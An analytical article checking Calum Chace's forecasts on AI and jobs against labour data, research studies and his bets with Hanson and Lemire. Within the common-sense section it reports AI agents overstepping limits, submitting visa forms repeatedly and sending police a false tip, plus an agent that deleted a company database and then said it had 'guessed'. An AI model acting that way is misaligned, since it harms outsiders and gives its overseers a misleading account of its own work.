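# Calum Chace's forecasts in Surviving AI and The Economic Singularity, checked against events

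## What did Chace predict, and how firmly?

Calum Chace, born in 1959, is a British writer and speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). He spent 30 years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, then retired in 2012 to concentrate on writing, according to Nikola Danaylov's *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (2016). He told the interviewer Simon Cocking that science fiction had persuaded him that intelligent machines were inevitable, "but not for millennia". Reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 1999 made him think they could come sooner.

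His forecasts appear mainly in two books. *Surviving AI* (2015) is a general introduction to the technology, its promise and its dangers. *The Economic Singularity* (2016) concentrates on the loss of paid work, and its first edition was subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Death of Capitalism*. Chace covered both subjects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018), then spent much of 2020 revising the two earlier books. Their third editions share opening parts on AI today and AI tomorrow. He changed the last part of *The Economic Singularity* so much that he gave the third edition (2020) a new subtitle about "the Promise of Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism". A fair test of his foresight has to start with the first editions and what he wrote and said around them, because by 2020 he had several more years of evidence.

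### Two singularities

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a variable becomes infinite and the normal rules stop working, as at the centre of a black hole. The computing pioneer John von Neumann applied the word to human affairs in the 1950s, and Kurzweil popularised it as a name for the arrival of superintelligence, as Chace (2025) recounted in Forbes. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at cognitive tasks.

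Chace uses "singularity" for two events. The technological singularity, as Chace (2015) defined it in *Two Singularities*, comes when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a superintelligence and changes the world faster than ordinary people can comprehend. An AGI is a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. The economic singularity is the point at which most people can no longer earn money, because machines do every paid task cheaper, better and faster. In *Surviving AI* he called it the moment when AI "renders most of us unemployed, and indeed unemployable", a line that the payroll company ADP quoted in *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018). By "unemployable" he meant that people would have no skill left that an employer would pay for, unlike those who lose their jobs in a recession and can expect to find others later.

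Chace has varied the share of people he expects to lose paid work. In a passage from the first edition of *The Economic Singularity* that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in a review, he asked whether machines would leave "a large minority of people – perhaps a majority" without it. His most frequent wording in 2015 and 2016 was "most people", and his 2025 article says "the vast majority". A country where 40% of adults cannot find work would be in deep trouble, but it would meet only the loosest of these versions. "Most people" is the sensible standard, and it means more than half.

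Chace called the economic event he predicted a singularity because he could not see what lay beyond it. He expected even Americans to accept a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work, once most of them were plainly unemployable. He worried more about a society in which a small minority owned the machines and did all the economic business while everyone else lived on handouts. He thought capitalism and liberal democracy had served people very well, but he doubted they would continue to, and he did not know what should replace them.

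Chace expected the economic singularity "well before" the technological one. That order fits his account of work, because an employer can replace an accountant or a driver with a machine that does only that job. He did not think machines would have real empathy before AGI, if then, but he thought they could fake it well enough for many caring jobs.

### The argument for mass unemployment

The core of his case in the first edition consists of three premises, which Hanson reproduced:

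1. It is possible to automate the cognitive and manual tasks that people carry out in their jobs.
2. Machine intelligence is approaching or overtaking people's ability to take in, process and pass on images and natural language.
3. Machine intelligence is improving exponentially, and will go on improving very fast even if the rate slows a little.

Anyone who accepts all three, Chace argued, must accept that mass unemployment within a few decades is "at least possible".

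Chace's argument depends most on his premise about images and language, because it links the technology to what people do at work. He wrote in *Economists can be surprisingly dangerous* that most employees take in information, process it and pass it on to someone else. He said machines had already passed humans at recognising images, were overtaking them at recognising speech, and were catching up at processing ordinary language. Service industries make up by far the largest part of most developed economies, so most people earned their living with these skills.

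This was also his answer to the standard objection from history. Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. Automation has made goods cheaper, which has raised demand and created jobs. Chace accepted this history, but argued that earlier machines replaced muscle, so displaced workers could move to jobs that used their minds. American farms had about 25 million working horses in 1900, and when machines replaced their muscle, the horses had no other skill to offer. Chace argued that people may be in the same position once machines can also do mental work, and he asked whether "peak human" was approaching in the workplace as "peak horse" once had.

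In an article also titled *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) answered two further replies from economists. The first was that people would work alongside machines and supply the creativity and empathy that machines lack. He answered that few jobs call for much creativity, and that a machine can combine old ideas in a new way without being conscious. The second was that new kinds of work would emerge that nobody can yet imagine. Against this he cited American labour statistics in which 80% of official job categories already existed in 1900 and 90% of workers were in occupations that existed then.

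Those figures support Chace's argument less than he supposed. They suggest that wholly new occupations have been a minor source of employment, but they also imply that old occupations grew enough to absorb millions of people whom machines had displaced from farming. An economy could do that again without creating any new occupations. Chace therefore needs his claim about cognition here too, because the old occupations will fail to absorb people only if machines also take the new openings in them.

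### Hanson's objections

Hanson agreed with Chace about the outcome but not the speed. According to Chace's book, Hanson thinks machines will eventually leave most humans unemployed, but only after many decades and probably centuries. He objected that the three premises contain almost nothing about speed. He asked why they could not have been true for centuries, with people slowly "approaching" full automation all that time and perhaps centuries still to go. Every earlier wave of automation also brought impressive demonstrations, which some people took as proof that this time was different.

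Chace has a partial answer. People could have said in any period that work might be automated, and almost as easily that machines were "approaching" human ability, but not that machines were "overtaking" it. No machine could recognise a face in 1916, and by 2016 some did it better than people. He could also point to a cause, deep learning, in which layered networks of artificial neurons learn from very large datasets, and which had become effective only in that decade. Yet he conceded in the same passage that the major applications were "still waiting in the wings", so his evidence in 2016 was largely the kind that Hanson distrusted.

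The objection about exponential growth is harder to answer. Hanson pointed out that rapid exponential progress is consistent with a fairly constant rate of job loss. In an invented example, jobs differ in the computing power a machine needs to do them, they are spread evenly along a scale of doublings, and computing power doubles every 18 months. If the easiest and hardest jobs are 20 doublings apart, each doubling removes 5% of jobs and the last one goes after 30 years. With the same exponential growth but a gap of 80 doublings, each doubling removes 1.25% and the process takes 120 years. A reader commenting on the review similarly said that "exponential" means little until someone states the doubling time and how far behind the machines are.

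Chace wrote that machines "get twice as good every eighteen months or so" and attributed this to Moore's Law. Thirty years at that pace is 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold gain. But Moore's Law describes computer hardware, and doubling a machine's processing power does not make it twice as good a lawyer. Chace also had no measure of how much processing power or skill machines would need to take over a given share of jobs. His premises therefore support his modest conclusion that mass unemployment was possible, but not the timescale of "within a few decades", which rests on his judgement that recent progress would continue and would be enough.

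Chace and Hanson also disagreed about what would happen as people lost their jobs. Chace wrote in the first edition that demand would fall faster than prices, and that economic contraction was "pretty much inevitable". Hanson called this an error, because an economy can do well while average demand is high and growing, even if median demand (that of the person in the middle) falls. If 90 households out of 100 lose half their income and the other ten gain more than the 90 have lost, total income rises, and markets can serve whoever has the money. Chace's three premises don't resolve this objection because they are about machines, not spending. His other reason for alarm is stronger, that a modern society cannot last with most of its citizens on the breadline. Hanson granted that the political system might have problems.

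### The dates

Chace gave few exact years, but most of his phrases can be read as rough deadlines. Some of these phrases come from his website, where his synopsis of *The Economic Singularity* is worded much like Hanson's summary of the first edition. His range for AGI comes from a November 2015 interview with Sophie Roell in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Forecast | Where he made it | How firmly | Falls due |
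|---|---|---|---|
| Machines beat humans at recognising images and understanding speech | First edition of *The Economic Singularity*, in Hanson | "likely" within a decade | 2026 |
| Machines have common sense | The same passage | "may even" within a decade | 2026 |
| Humans no longer do most manual jobs in factories and warehouses | Article of July 2016, Chace | "hard to see" otherwise in a couple of decades | About 2036 |
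| AI automates jobs out of existence | Article of September 2015, Chace | "will happen" in three decades | About 2045 |
| Most humans cannot work for money | Synopsis of *The Economic Singularity*, Chace | "will not be able to", within a few decades | 2045 to 2050 |
| AGI arrives | Interview of November 2015, Roell | "possible" in four to eight decades | 2055 to 2095 |
| Superintelligence arrives | Article of September 2015, Chace | "quite likely this century" | 2100 |

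The deadline of 2045 to 2050 for the central forecast involves some interpretation, because "a few decades" is a loose phrase. In the interview with Roell, Chace said that for AGI it meant "somewhere between 4 and 8 decades". He was more definite about jobs. In 2015 he wrote of "the coming three decades", and in the synopsis he called the end of paid work the most important development facing humanity in the first half of the century. When he spoke to the Mixed Migration Centre in 2019, he still put it about 30 years away.

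Chace was more cautious about AGI in the books than the table might suggest. Derek Sivers's 2019 reading notes on *Surviving AI*, which predate the third edition, list the three questions Chace considered biggest: whether people can build an AGI, when, and whether it will be safe. Only the first came close to having an answer, which was "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". The range of 2055 to 2095 therefore comes from the interview, not from a book.

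His confidence also varied with the occasion. In September 2015 Chace wrote that automation of jobs "will happen". Ten weeks later he told Roell "we don't know for sure will happen, and we certainly don't know when" about technological unemployment, meaning lasting and widespread joblessness caused by machines. In July 2016 he announced a book arguing that most humans would become unemployable, and a few lines later allowed that the economists might be right, writing that "we just don't know yet". He gave no probabilities for any of this. He seems to have thought mass unemployment by mid-century considerably more likely than not, and to have wanted people to prepare for it even if they thought it much less likely.

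### Which statements can be scored

A forecast is met if the event happened by its deadline, and missed if the deadline passed without it. If the deadline has not passed, the forecast is not yet due, though the evidence so far can make it seem more or less likely to be met. Some forecasts are too vague to score. In the synopsis of *Surviving AI*, his earlier book, Chace wrote that AI would "change everything in our lives" in the coming decades, and no observation could settle that. The first edition's claim of a "profound impact on the job market" is also too vague unless someone specifies how large an impact counts as profound. His prediction of economic contraction depends on mass unemployment coming first, so it is not yet due either.

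Chace's arguments that something is possible need to be judged differently from his predictions. "Technological unemployment is not impossible", he wrote, and he called economists who ruled it out complacent. Because he said only that it could happen, full employment in 2026 or 2046 would not refute him, and technological unemployment would not earn him credit as a forecaster.

Chace also wrote short scenarios that he calls un-forecasts. He set the first in 2025, with almost all of America's professional drivers out of work, and added a note that it "is not a prediction". He explained that predictions are almost always wrong, so the future would certainly not turn out exactly like this. He wanted to make technological unemployment feel less abstract and to help people plan, since he believed that people who have thought through enough scenarios will react faster when a dangerous trend begins.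 He repeated the note under *Future bites 3 abundance accelerated*, in which a desperate government pays people extra to give up their jobs to others. The 2018 book has a chapter called "Protopian Un-forecast".

In a three-part article from around the time of the 2016 book, Chace likewise described one danger for each of the next three decades, and warned that these "are not forecasts, and the timings are just wild guesses". In his scenario for the 2020s, people in every trade panic when they see drivers lose their jobs, and house prices tumble. In the 2030s, governments bungle the introduction of UBI and riots follow. By the early 2040s, most people live comfortably on UBI while the very rich turn into something like a separate species. He also gives a happier version of each decade, in which leaders act in time.

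It would be unfair to mark any of these dates as a miss, but they are evidence of how Chace thought the change might unfold, particularly where he repeated himself. He put the mass unemployment of drivers in the mid-2020s in both this article and the first un-forecast, so he evidently found that date plausible enough to plan around. Part of the story also appears, without the date, among his real forecasts. He wrote in his synopsis that self-driving cars would "probably be the canary in the coal mine" that woke everyone else up. He can fairly be held to the prediction that drivers would lose their work early and visibly, but not to the year 2025.

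## Have jobs disappeared as he expected?

### Drivers

Chace expected drivers to be the first large group to lose their work, as he described in his first un-forecast. He probably wrote it around the end of 2016, since the next one in the series looks back on "the five years of President Trump". In Chace's version of 2025, self-driving trucks, buses, taxis and delivery vans are normal, and almost all of America's five million professional drivers are out of work. A few have retrained as coders, but most live on welfare or on smaller earnings from gig work. The federal government, afraid of unrest, replaces 80% of their income for two years, and other people on welfare protest that they get less. Employers are also laying off many thousands of the country's 1.3 million lawyers, and the government cannot afford to replace their salaries on the same terms.

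None of this counts as a prediction, but at about the same time Chace made a real forecast about some of the same workers. He told Daniel Lemire, a Canadian computer science professor, in an email that by 2030 official statistics would show fewer than 250,000 tractor-trailer drivers in the United States, down from about 1.7 million at the time. Lemire bet $100 against him and published the terms in *Betting against techno-unemployment* (2017). Chace wins if the number drops below 250,000 in any year through 2030, and the loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Chace wrote in *Betting on technological unemployment* that neither man could see the future, but both were "fairly confident".

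The number of drivers has risen by about a fifth since the two men made their bet. American employers had 2,062,040 heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers in May 2025, according to officeblues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, a page that republishes official survey data. The survey leaves out the self-employed. For Chace to win, the total would now have to fall by 88%, or about a third every year for five years.

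More recent figures show no such fall. Trucking companies employed about 1.47 million people across all occupations in October 2026, slightly more than in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. During an earlier slump, the industry's total hours worked fell by 4.1% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024. But output fell by 4.4% in 2023, so a shortage of freight explains much of the decline. Output per hour should climb steeply if machines are replacing drivers, but it fell in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and even after rising by 3.9% in 2024 it was just below its 2020 level. Regular driverless freight service on American public roads began only in spring 2025, when the company Aurora opened a route between Dallas and Houston.

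Lemire's reasons for betting as he did have held up well. He thought people underestimate the gap between a working demonstration and general use, and pointed out that New Jersey and Oregon still banned self-service petrol stations decades after other states had adopted them. He also argued that an occupation can shrink without throwing its members out of work, because people retire or move on and fewer newcomers join. His example was American newspapers, which employed half a million people in 1990 and 180,000 in 2016, a loss of about 4% a year. Internet publishing added some 200,000 jobs over the same period. For Chace's forecast to come true, trucking would have had to shrink by at least 13% a year from the start. Lemire expected a shortage of drivers as the population aged. The official outlook is closer to his view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*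 projects 4% growth between 2022 and 2032, with many of the openings coming from drivers who retire or change occupation.

Robotaxis have made more visible progress. *The End of Human Drivers* (2025), an investor's blog post from Tremendous, reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, had over a thousand cars in five markets by September 2025. It puts the number of Americans who drive for a living at about seven million. Even if Waymo's fleet has since grown tenfold and each car, working day and night, does the work of four people, that would amount to 40,000 jobs. This is well under 1% of all driving jobs and about 3% of the 1.4 million people who drive mainly for gig platforms. Drivers in some cities would notice a loss of that size, but it is far smaller than in the scenario.

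Like many others, Chace overestimated the speed of this change. Quartz's *Autonomous cars will destroy millions of jobs and reshape the US economy* forecast that driverless cars would be commonplace by 2025 and that virtually all of nearly six million driving jobs would disappear within 10 to 15 years. A December 2016 White House report forecast that self-driving vehicles would replace two to three million drivers over 15 years, according to The Journalist's Resource. Unlike most of these forecasters, Chace agreed to a bet with a number, a deadline and a stake. It remains open until 2030, but he is very likely to lose it.

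Chace also expected drivers to be the "canary in the coal mine", losing their jobs early enough to alert everyone else. He was wrong about the order of events. Chatbots and programs that write code caused the alarm about AI and work instead, and it reached office workers while there were still about two million truck drivers.

### The other occupations he named

Chace returned several times to the same sequence of job losses. In the series that runs to *Future Bites 8*, drivers go first, followed by call centre and shop staff, and then the professions. One scenario has large job cuts in most professions in the early 2030s. In another, unemployment soars during the 2020s as car insurers, call centres and fast food outlets automate, while trainee posts for accountants, lawyers and architects dry up. These scenarios are useful mainly as a record of which jobs he thought most exposed.

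**Call centres and shops.** Customer service representatives were still among the ten largest American occupations in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). There were also 3.9 million shop salespeople and as many fast food and counter workers. Call centres are a natural target for systems that handle ordinary language, and some companies have tried to replace their staff. The payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service agents with AI, then changed course when quality dropped, according to Contrary Research's *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave*. This shows that an employer can wrongly believe a machine is ready to do a job, but one company's retreat is weak evidence about an industry, particularly as the systems keep improving.

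**Lawyers.** In the 2025 scenario, thousands of lawyers lose their jobs. The nearest official figure covers all managers and professionals. Their unemployment rate averaged 2.5% in 2025, compared with 4.3% for the whole workforce, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation*. The group includes 73 million people, so its rate can't show whether a few thousand legal jobs were lost, but it does show that there was no general collapse of professional work.

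In Chace's third un-forecast, machines are taking over the work of radiographers. In Britain, a radiographer positions the patient and operates the scanner, while a radiologist is a doctor who interprets the image. Image recognition threatens radiologists' jobs much more directly, and Chace may have meant them. American health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026. That total doesn't show what happened to either occupation, but it makes mass job losses in the sector unlikely.

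**Factories and warehouses.** Chace forecast that humans would no longer do most of the manual jobs in factories and warehouses by about 2036. Halfway to that date, American manufacturers had added 117,000 jobs since a low point in December 2025. Warehouse employment was shrinking slowly. It peaked at 1,939,300 in March 2022 and was at least 5% lower by the end of 2025, according to figures in Kingston's *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*. Headcounts are an imperfect test of this forecast, because robots could take on a growing share of the work while rising output kept the number of people steady. Even so, nearly all of the change Chace forecast has yet to happen.

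### Employment in the United States and Britain

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It fell because people left the labour force, meaning that they neither had a job nor were looking for one. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, but the number with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The share of people aged 16 and over in the labour force dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%, with little net change after January.

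Technological unemployment could take the form, among others, of more people giving up on work, which the headline unemployment rate would miss. Of the 105 million Americans outside the labour force, 5.5 million said they wanted a job, and only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed there was none for them. Most of the rest are retired, studying, ill or caring for someone. Employers were hiring slowly. They added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, and the total barely changed in November.

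The employment-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over with a job, is a better measure of how far away the economic singularity is. It was 59.3% in November, down from 59.6% a year earlier. Many people without jobs are not looking for work, so a drop below 50% would not by itself mean that most people could no longer earn money. If most of today's workers lost their jobs, the ratio would fall below 30%.

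Unemployment in Britain fell slightly to 4.6% in July to September 2026, and EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) put the rise in employment at 155,000. Vacancies fell to 690,000 on early estimates, and the Office for National Statistics warned that changes to its survey made short-term movements less certain. Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026) noted that youth unemployment remained high, and a report recommended overhauling the support that helps young people into work or training. Youth unemployment has many causes, and these figures don't show how much of it is due to AI.

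In mid-2026 Chace described the world's largest economies as "close to full employment" and accepted that AI systems were not yet taking over whole jobs at scale. He blamed their unreliability, which he thinks comes mainly from a lack of common sense about the world. When economists complain that no data support his thesis, he replies that there were no data about international air travel in 1908 either.

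That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks full employment today proves him wrong about 2045, but it doesn't defend his earlier account of how the change would begin. In the first edition of *The Economic Singularity*, Chace found it hard to believe that a decade of progress in AI would not have a "profound impact on the job market". Hanson, in *On Economic Singularity*, said he would happily bet against such an impact. American unemployment was 4.0% at the end of that decade, which fits Hanson's view better than Chace's.

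Chace assigned three dangers to successive decades, and only the first, a panic in the 2020s, could have happened by now. He expected people to panic when they saw drivers losing their jobs, which has not happened. He hoped political leaders would prevent the panic by showing that they had a realistic plan for the transition, but he says there is still no such plan. For the 2040s, he feared a split that he called "the Gods and the Useless", a name he took from the historian Yuval Harari. In his happy version of that decade, the very rich agree to hand their AI over to communal ownership, managed through a blockchain (a shared digital ledger).

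### Evidence of an effect on young workers

National totals could hide damage to a small group. The best-known evidence of such damage is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers to track employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Those affected included young software developers and customer service staff. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

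The obvious alternative explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same company, so that a firm cutting all its staff would not produce the result. They also found the decline mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and much less where it helps them do their own work. These findings make AI a plausible cause but do not prove it, because companies may cut junior posts first for reasons that happen to coincide with exposure to AI.

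Studies of broader groups found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used chatbots, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix of jobs in the US changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the shift began before the release.

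These findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a sizeable fall in their employment would barely change a national average. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and a study of people who already have jobs can miss those who can't get one. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so they don't set an upper limit on future job losses.

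The American payroll result is the best evidence for Chace's view so far. It resembles his scenario in which trainee posts in the professions disappear during the 2020s, and it fits his argument that this wave of automation threatens mental work. But a scenario is not a forecast, so he gets no credit for the resemblance, just as he gets no blame for what he wrote about drivers in 2025. The result is also only a 13% relative decline in one age group, far short of a society in which most people cannot earn a living.

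### Did most of today's jobs exist in 1900?

Whether those young people find other work depends partly on how readily an economy creates it. Chace thought history gave little reason for optimism, because 90% of Americans worked in jobs that had existed in 1900. *New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that had not existed in 1940, which seems to contradict him.

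The two figures differ mainly because Chace counted broad occupations, while Autor and his colleagues counted new job titles. They picked out the titles that the Census Bureau had added each decade to its index, which clerks use to sort people's answers about their work into occupations. A wind turbine technician has a new title but belongs to the old occupation of people who maintain machinery, so the job existed in 1900 by Chace's count but is new by theirs.

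Whether the work of today's two million heavy-truck drivers counts as a new occupation depends on how we define it. Hardly anyone drove a motor truck in 1900, but many people moved goods by horse and cart. The occupation is therefore old if we define it as moving goods by road, but new if we define it by its skills and equipment. The same difficulty arises with the million or so Americans whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as project management specialists, since people managed projects long before project management was a profession.

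The narrower definition suits Chace's question better. He wanted to know whether displaced people would find new work that employers would pay for, and a new speciality within an old occupation counts just as much as a new occupation. People have repeatedly found new kinds of paid work, much of it within old occupations, so he was wrong to say that past experience gives no support to the economists.

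Autor and his colleagues also found that new work tends to appear where technology adds to what people can do, and that automation slows its growth. Over the last four decades of their data, automation reduced the demand for labour more strongly than before, while the technologies that raise demand did not strengthen to match. So the balance between these two effects was already moving in the direction Chace feared before modern AI arrived.

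## Has AI advanced as he expected?

### Images and speech

In the first edition of *The Economic Singularity*, Chace forecast that within a decade machines would probably be better than humans at recognising faces and other images and "better at understanding and responding to human speech", and might even have common sense. Hanson quoted the passage in a July 2016 review, so the decade ended in mid-2026.

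Chace was right about image recognition, but it was a safe forecast because he believed machines had already overtaken people at it. Machines soon did the same with faces. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and his colleagues asked professional face examiners and four computer programs to judge whether difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. All four programs scored within the human range, and the newest beat the median examiner. Face recognition systems can also search millions of photographs for a match, which no person could do.

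His wording on speech is ambiguous, since "better" could mean better than people or better than the machines of 2016. Machines have improved since 2016, so only the comparison with people is worth testing. Three months after Hanson's review, researchers at Microsoft reported a system that transcribed recorded telephone calls about as accurately as professional transcribers, who got roughly 6% of the words wrong. But in *Robodamus*, a review of his own forecasts for 2017, Chace conceded that machines still fell short of people in noisy places. A year later, in *Forecasts reviewed*, he called Amazon's assistant Alexa "pretty good, but not yet a reliable stenographer".

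Today's assistants transcribe ordinary speech in dozens of languages and answer spoken questions on almost any subject, a range no single person can match. So Chace was right about recognising speech and, on most tests, about responding to it. Understanding is harder to judge, because listeners rely on knowledge of the world, much of it common sense, to work out what a speaker means.

### The bet with Hanson

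Chace took his hope about common sense from Geoffrey Hinton, whose team set off the boom in deep learning by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012. In May 2015 Hinton said he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered $5,000 against $100 that "full human level common sense AI" would not arrive within ten years. Chace accepted in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and joked that Hanson was betting against Hinton's judgement, not Chace's. The deadline was 23 July 2026, more than a year after Hinton's decade ended. Hanson probably published the review on or just before 23 July 2016, since Lemire (2016) discussed the bet in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?* on 25 July.

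Chace could accept the bet without thinking he would probably win. At 50 to 1, it was worth taking for anyone who put the chance above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If Chace thought the chance was 10%, his expected gain was $410. Hanson had to be more than 98% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. Lemire, who would later bet against Chace on truck drivers, took Chace's side at these odds. He admitted that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense, but argued that deep learning had shown that engineers can build working software without understanding how it works, and that companies had a strong incentive to try.

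Chace and Hanson never agreed on a definition of common sense. Chace wrote in *Common-sense, Einstein* that "you know it when you see it", and they left the decision to David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists group. They also described the bet differently. Hanson offered a bet about "full human level" common sense, while Chace wrote that he would win if Hinton was right, and stressed that common sense falls a long way short of AGI. A commenter on the review noticed that Hanson's standard could be much higher than the one Chace and Hinton had in mind.

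Neither side seems to have published Wood's verdict. Wood and Chace now host the London Futurists podcast together, so Wood has good reason to explain his verdict publicly.

### Do machines have common sense?

Chace described common sense as a mental model of the world that lets someone predict the results of an action. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London. If someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience, people will put up their hands to protect themselves, and there will probably be some damage and certainly some upset. A machine without common sense could predict very little of this. Current language models pass this test easily. They describe the raised hands, injuries and outrage, and give a suitably different answer if the object is a cushion.

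Predicting real events is a harder version of the same test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the models had kept improving. The objection weakens the claim of parity, but a machine that comes close to the best human forecasters must still have something like the model of the world that Chace described.

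AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do worse when they have to act on what they know. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), these included submitting visa forms on a State Department website about 20 times and giving the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Chace's interview on Future Around & Find Out's *It would be humanity's biggest ever unforced error* covered another case, in which an agent wiped a company's database and then said it had "guessed".

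A few incidents can't show how often agents fail, and people delete databases too. Claude may also have understood the consequences of a false tip but thought the police website was part of a test. But telling a real situation from an exercise is part of common sense, and an adult employee would rarely make that mistake.

Researchers had noticed this gap in earlier models. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two of them discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, one of them, Ege Erdil, thought that models' failures at simple planning revealed deep gaps in their ability to act, even though the same models could solve olympiad mathematics problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Chace was still complaining about their lack of common sense in mid-2026.

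That comes close to conceding the bet on Hanson's terms. By the definition in his book, Chace has a good case that machines acquired common sense in time, but an agent that can't be trusted with a database does not have full human-level common sense. Lemire's proposed test lies between these standards. He wanted software to pick an unfamiliar game from an app store and play it competently within minutes, without instructions or thousands of practice attempts. Playing simple games as well as a five-year-old would be enough. This is a better test than asking about chairs, because the software has to act in an unfamiliar setting.

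The verdict matters more for Chace's $100 than for his record, because he wrote only that machines "may even" have common sense, which is too cautious to count as a failed forecast. Hinton took a greater risk by saying he expected them to have it, and he came much closer to being right than Hanson's odds implied.

### A million times more powerful

In an interview for the Mixed Migration Review (2019), Chace said that if "Moore's law or something like it" continued, machines would be 128 times more powerful in 10 years, 8,000 times in 20 and a million times in 30. He was again assuming a doubling every 18 months, which gives 6.7 doublings in 10 years, 13.3 in 20 and 20 in 30. He rounded the first two to 7 and 13. Without the rounding, machines would be about 100 times more powerful after 10 years and 10,000 times after 20.

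Chace's arithmetic is fine, but he did not settle on what was doubling. In the same interview he talked about machines doubling their "speed", becoming more "powerful" and ending up "a million times smarter". These are different things, and those that researchers can measure have grown at very different rates. Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, measured the speed and price-performance of the chips that AI developers use. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, estimated the growth of training compute, the total calculation used to build a model. This table extends these rates into the future.

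| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chace's assumption | 18 months | 100 times | 1 million times |
| Speed of an AI chip | 2.3 years | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| Calculations per dollar on AI chips | 2.1 years | 27 times | 20,000 times |
| Training compute of leading models | 5 to 6 months | 1 to 10 million times | Too fast to last |

Chips have improved more slowly than Chace assumed. Designers gained roughly another factor of ten by switching to less precise arithmetic, which works well enough for AI, but they can't repeat this indefinitely. Training compute has grown much faster than he assumed because companies also bought many more chips and ran them for longer, though they can't keep multiplying their spending for 30 years.

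The choice of quantity matters because Chace gave these figures as his reason for expecting mass unemployment in about 30 years. At the measured rate, chips would take 46 years to become a million times faster, which postpones the date from 2049 to 2065. Training compute would grow a millionfold in about ten years, which brings the date forward to 2029. We can't use his figures to choose between these dates without knowing how much computing power machines need to replace most workers.

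### His yearly forecasts

Chace also marked his own short-term forecasts. He gave himself five points out of 12 for 2017 and called the result "a bit rubbish". He was right that neural networks that learn without labelled examples would produce some of the most impressive results, that more people would talk to their computers, and that virtual reality headsets would still be too heavy for serious gamers. He gave himself half a point for machines matching people at more skills, because the program Libratus had beaten some of the best poker players, and another half for company bosses taking AI seriously. He gave no explicit mark for his forecasts about self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices, but the other marks add up to four, so these must have earned him one point between them.

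Most of his wrong forecasts were about how people and organisations would respond to AI. He expected some multinationals to replace their translators with AI, more people to accept that mass unemployment was coming, and the debate about UBI to become more realistic. He also wrongly expected machine learning to greatly reduce fake news, and researchers to demonstrate computer models of the brains of very small animals. He was better at predicting what the technology could do than how quickly people would adopt it or change their minds, and his forecast about truck drivers has the same weakness.

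Chace claimed a 50% success rate on his eight forecasts for 2018, but he marked them generously. He had written in *Some AI forecasts for 2018* that "almost all big non-tech companies" would work hard to deploy AI. When he marked this as correct, he dropped "almost all big" and cited as evidence the conversation at events where he spoke. He had also forecast reports of people being amazed that the customer service assistant they were messaging was a chatbot. He counted this as a hit because of Google Duplex, which telephones businesses to make bookings.

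Chace's example of a scientific breakthrough that was impossible without AI was the discovery that triclosan, a toothpaste ingredient, might work against malaria. An AI system called Eve helped the researchers, but they might have made the discovery without it. A strict marker might count only one of his forecasts as clearly right, his forecast that voice recognition would not quite be good enough for dictating emails and reports.

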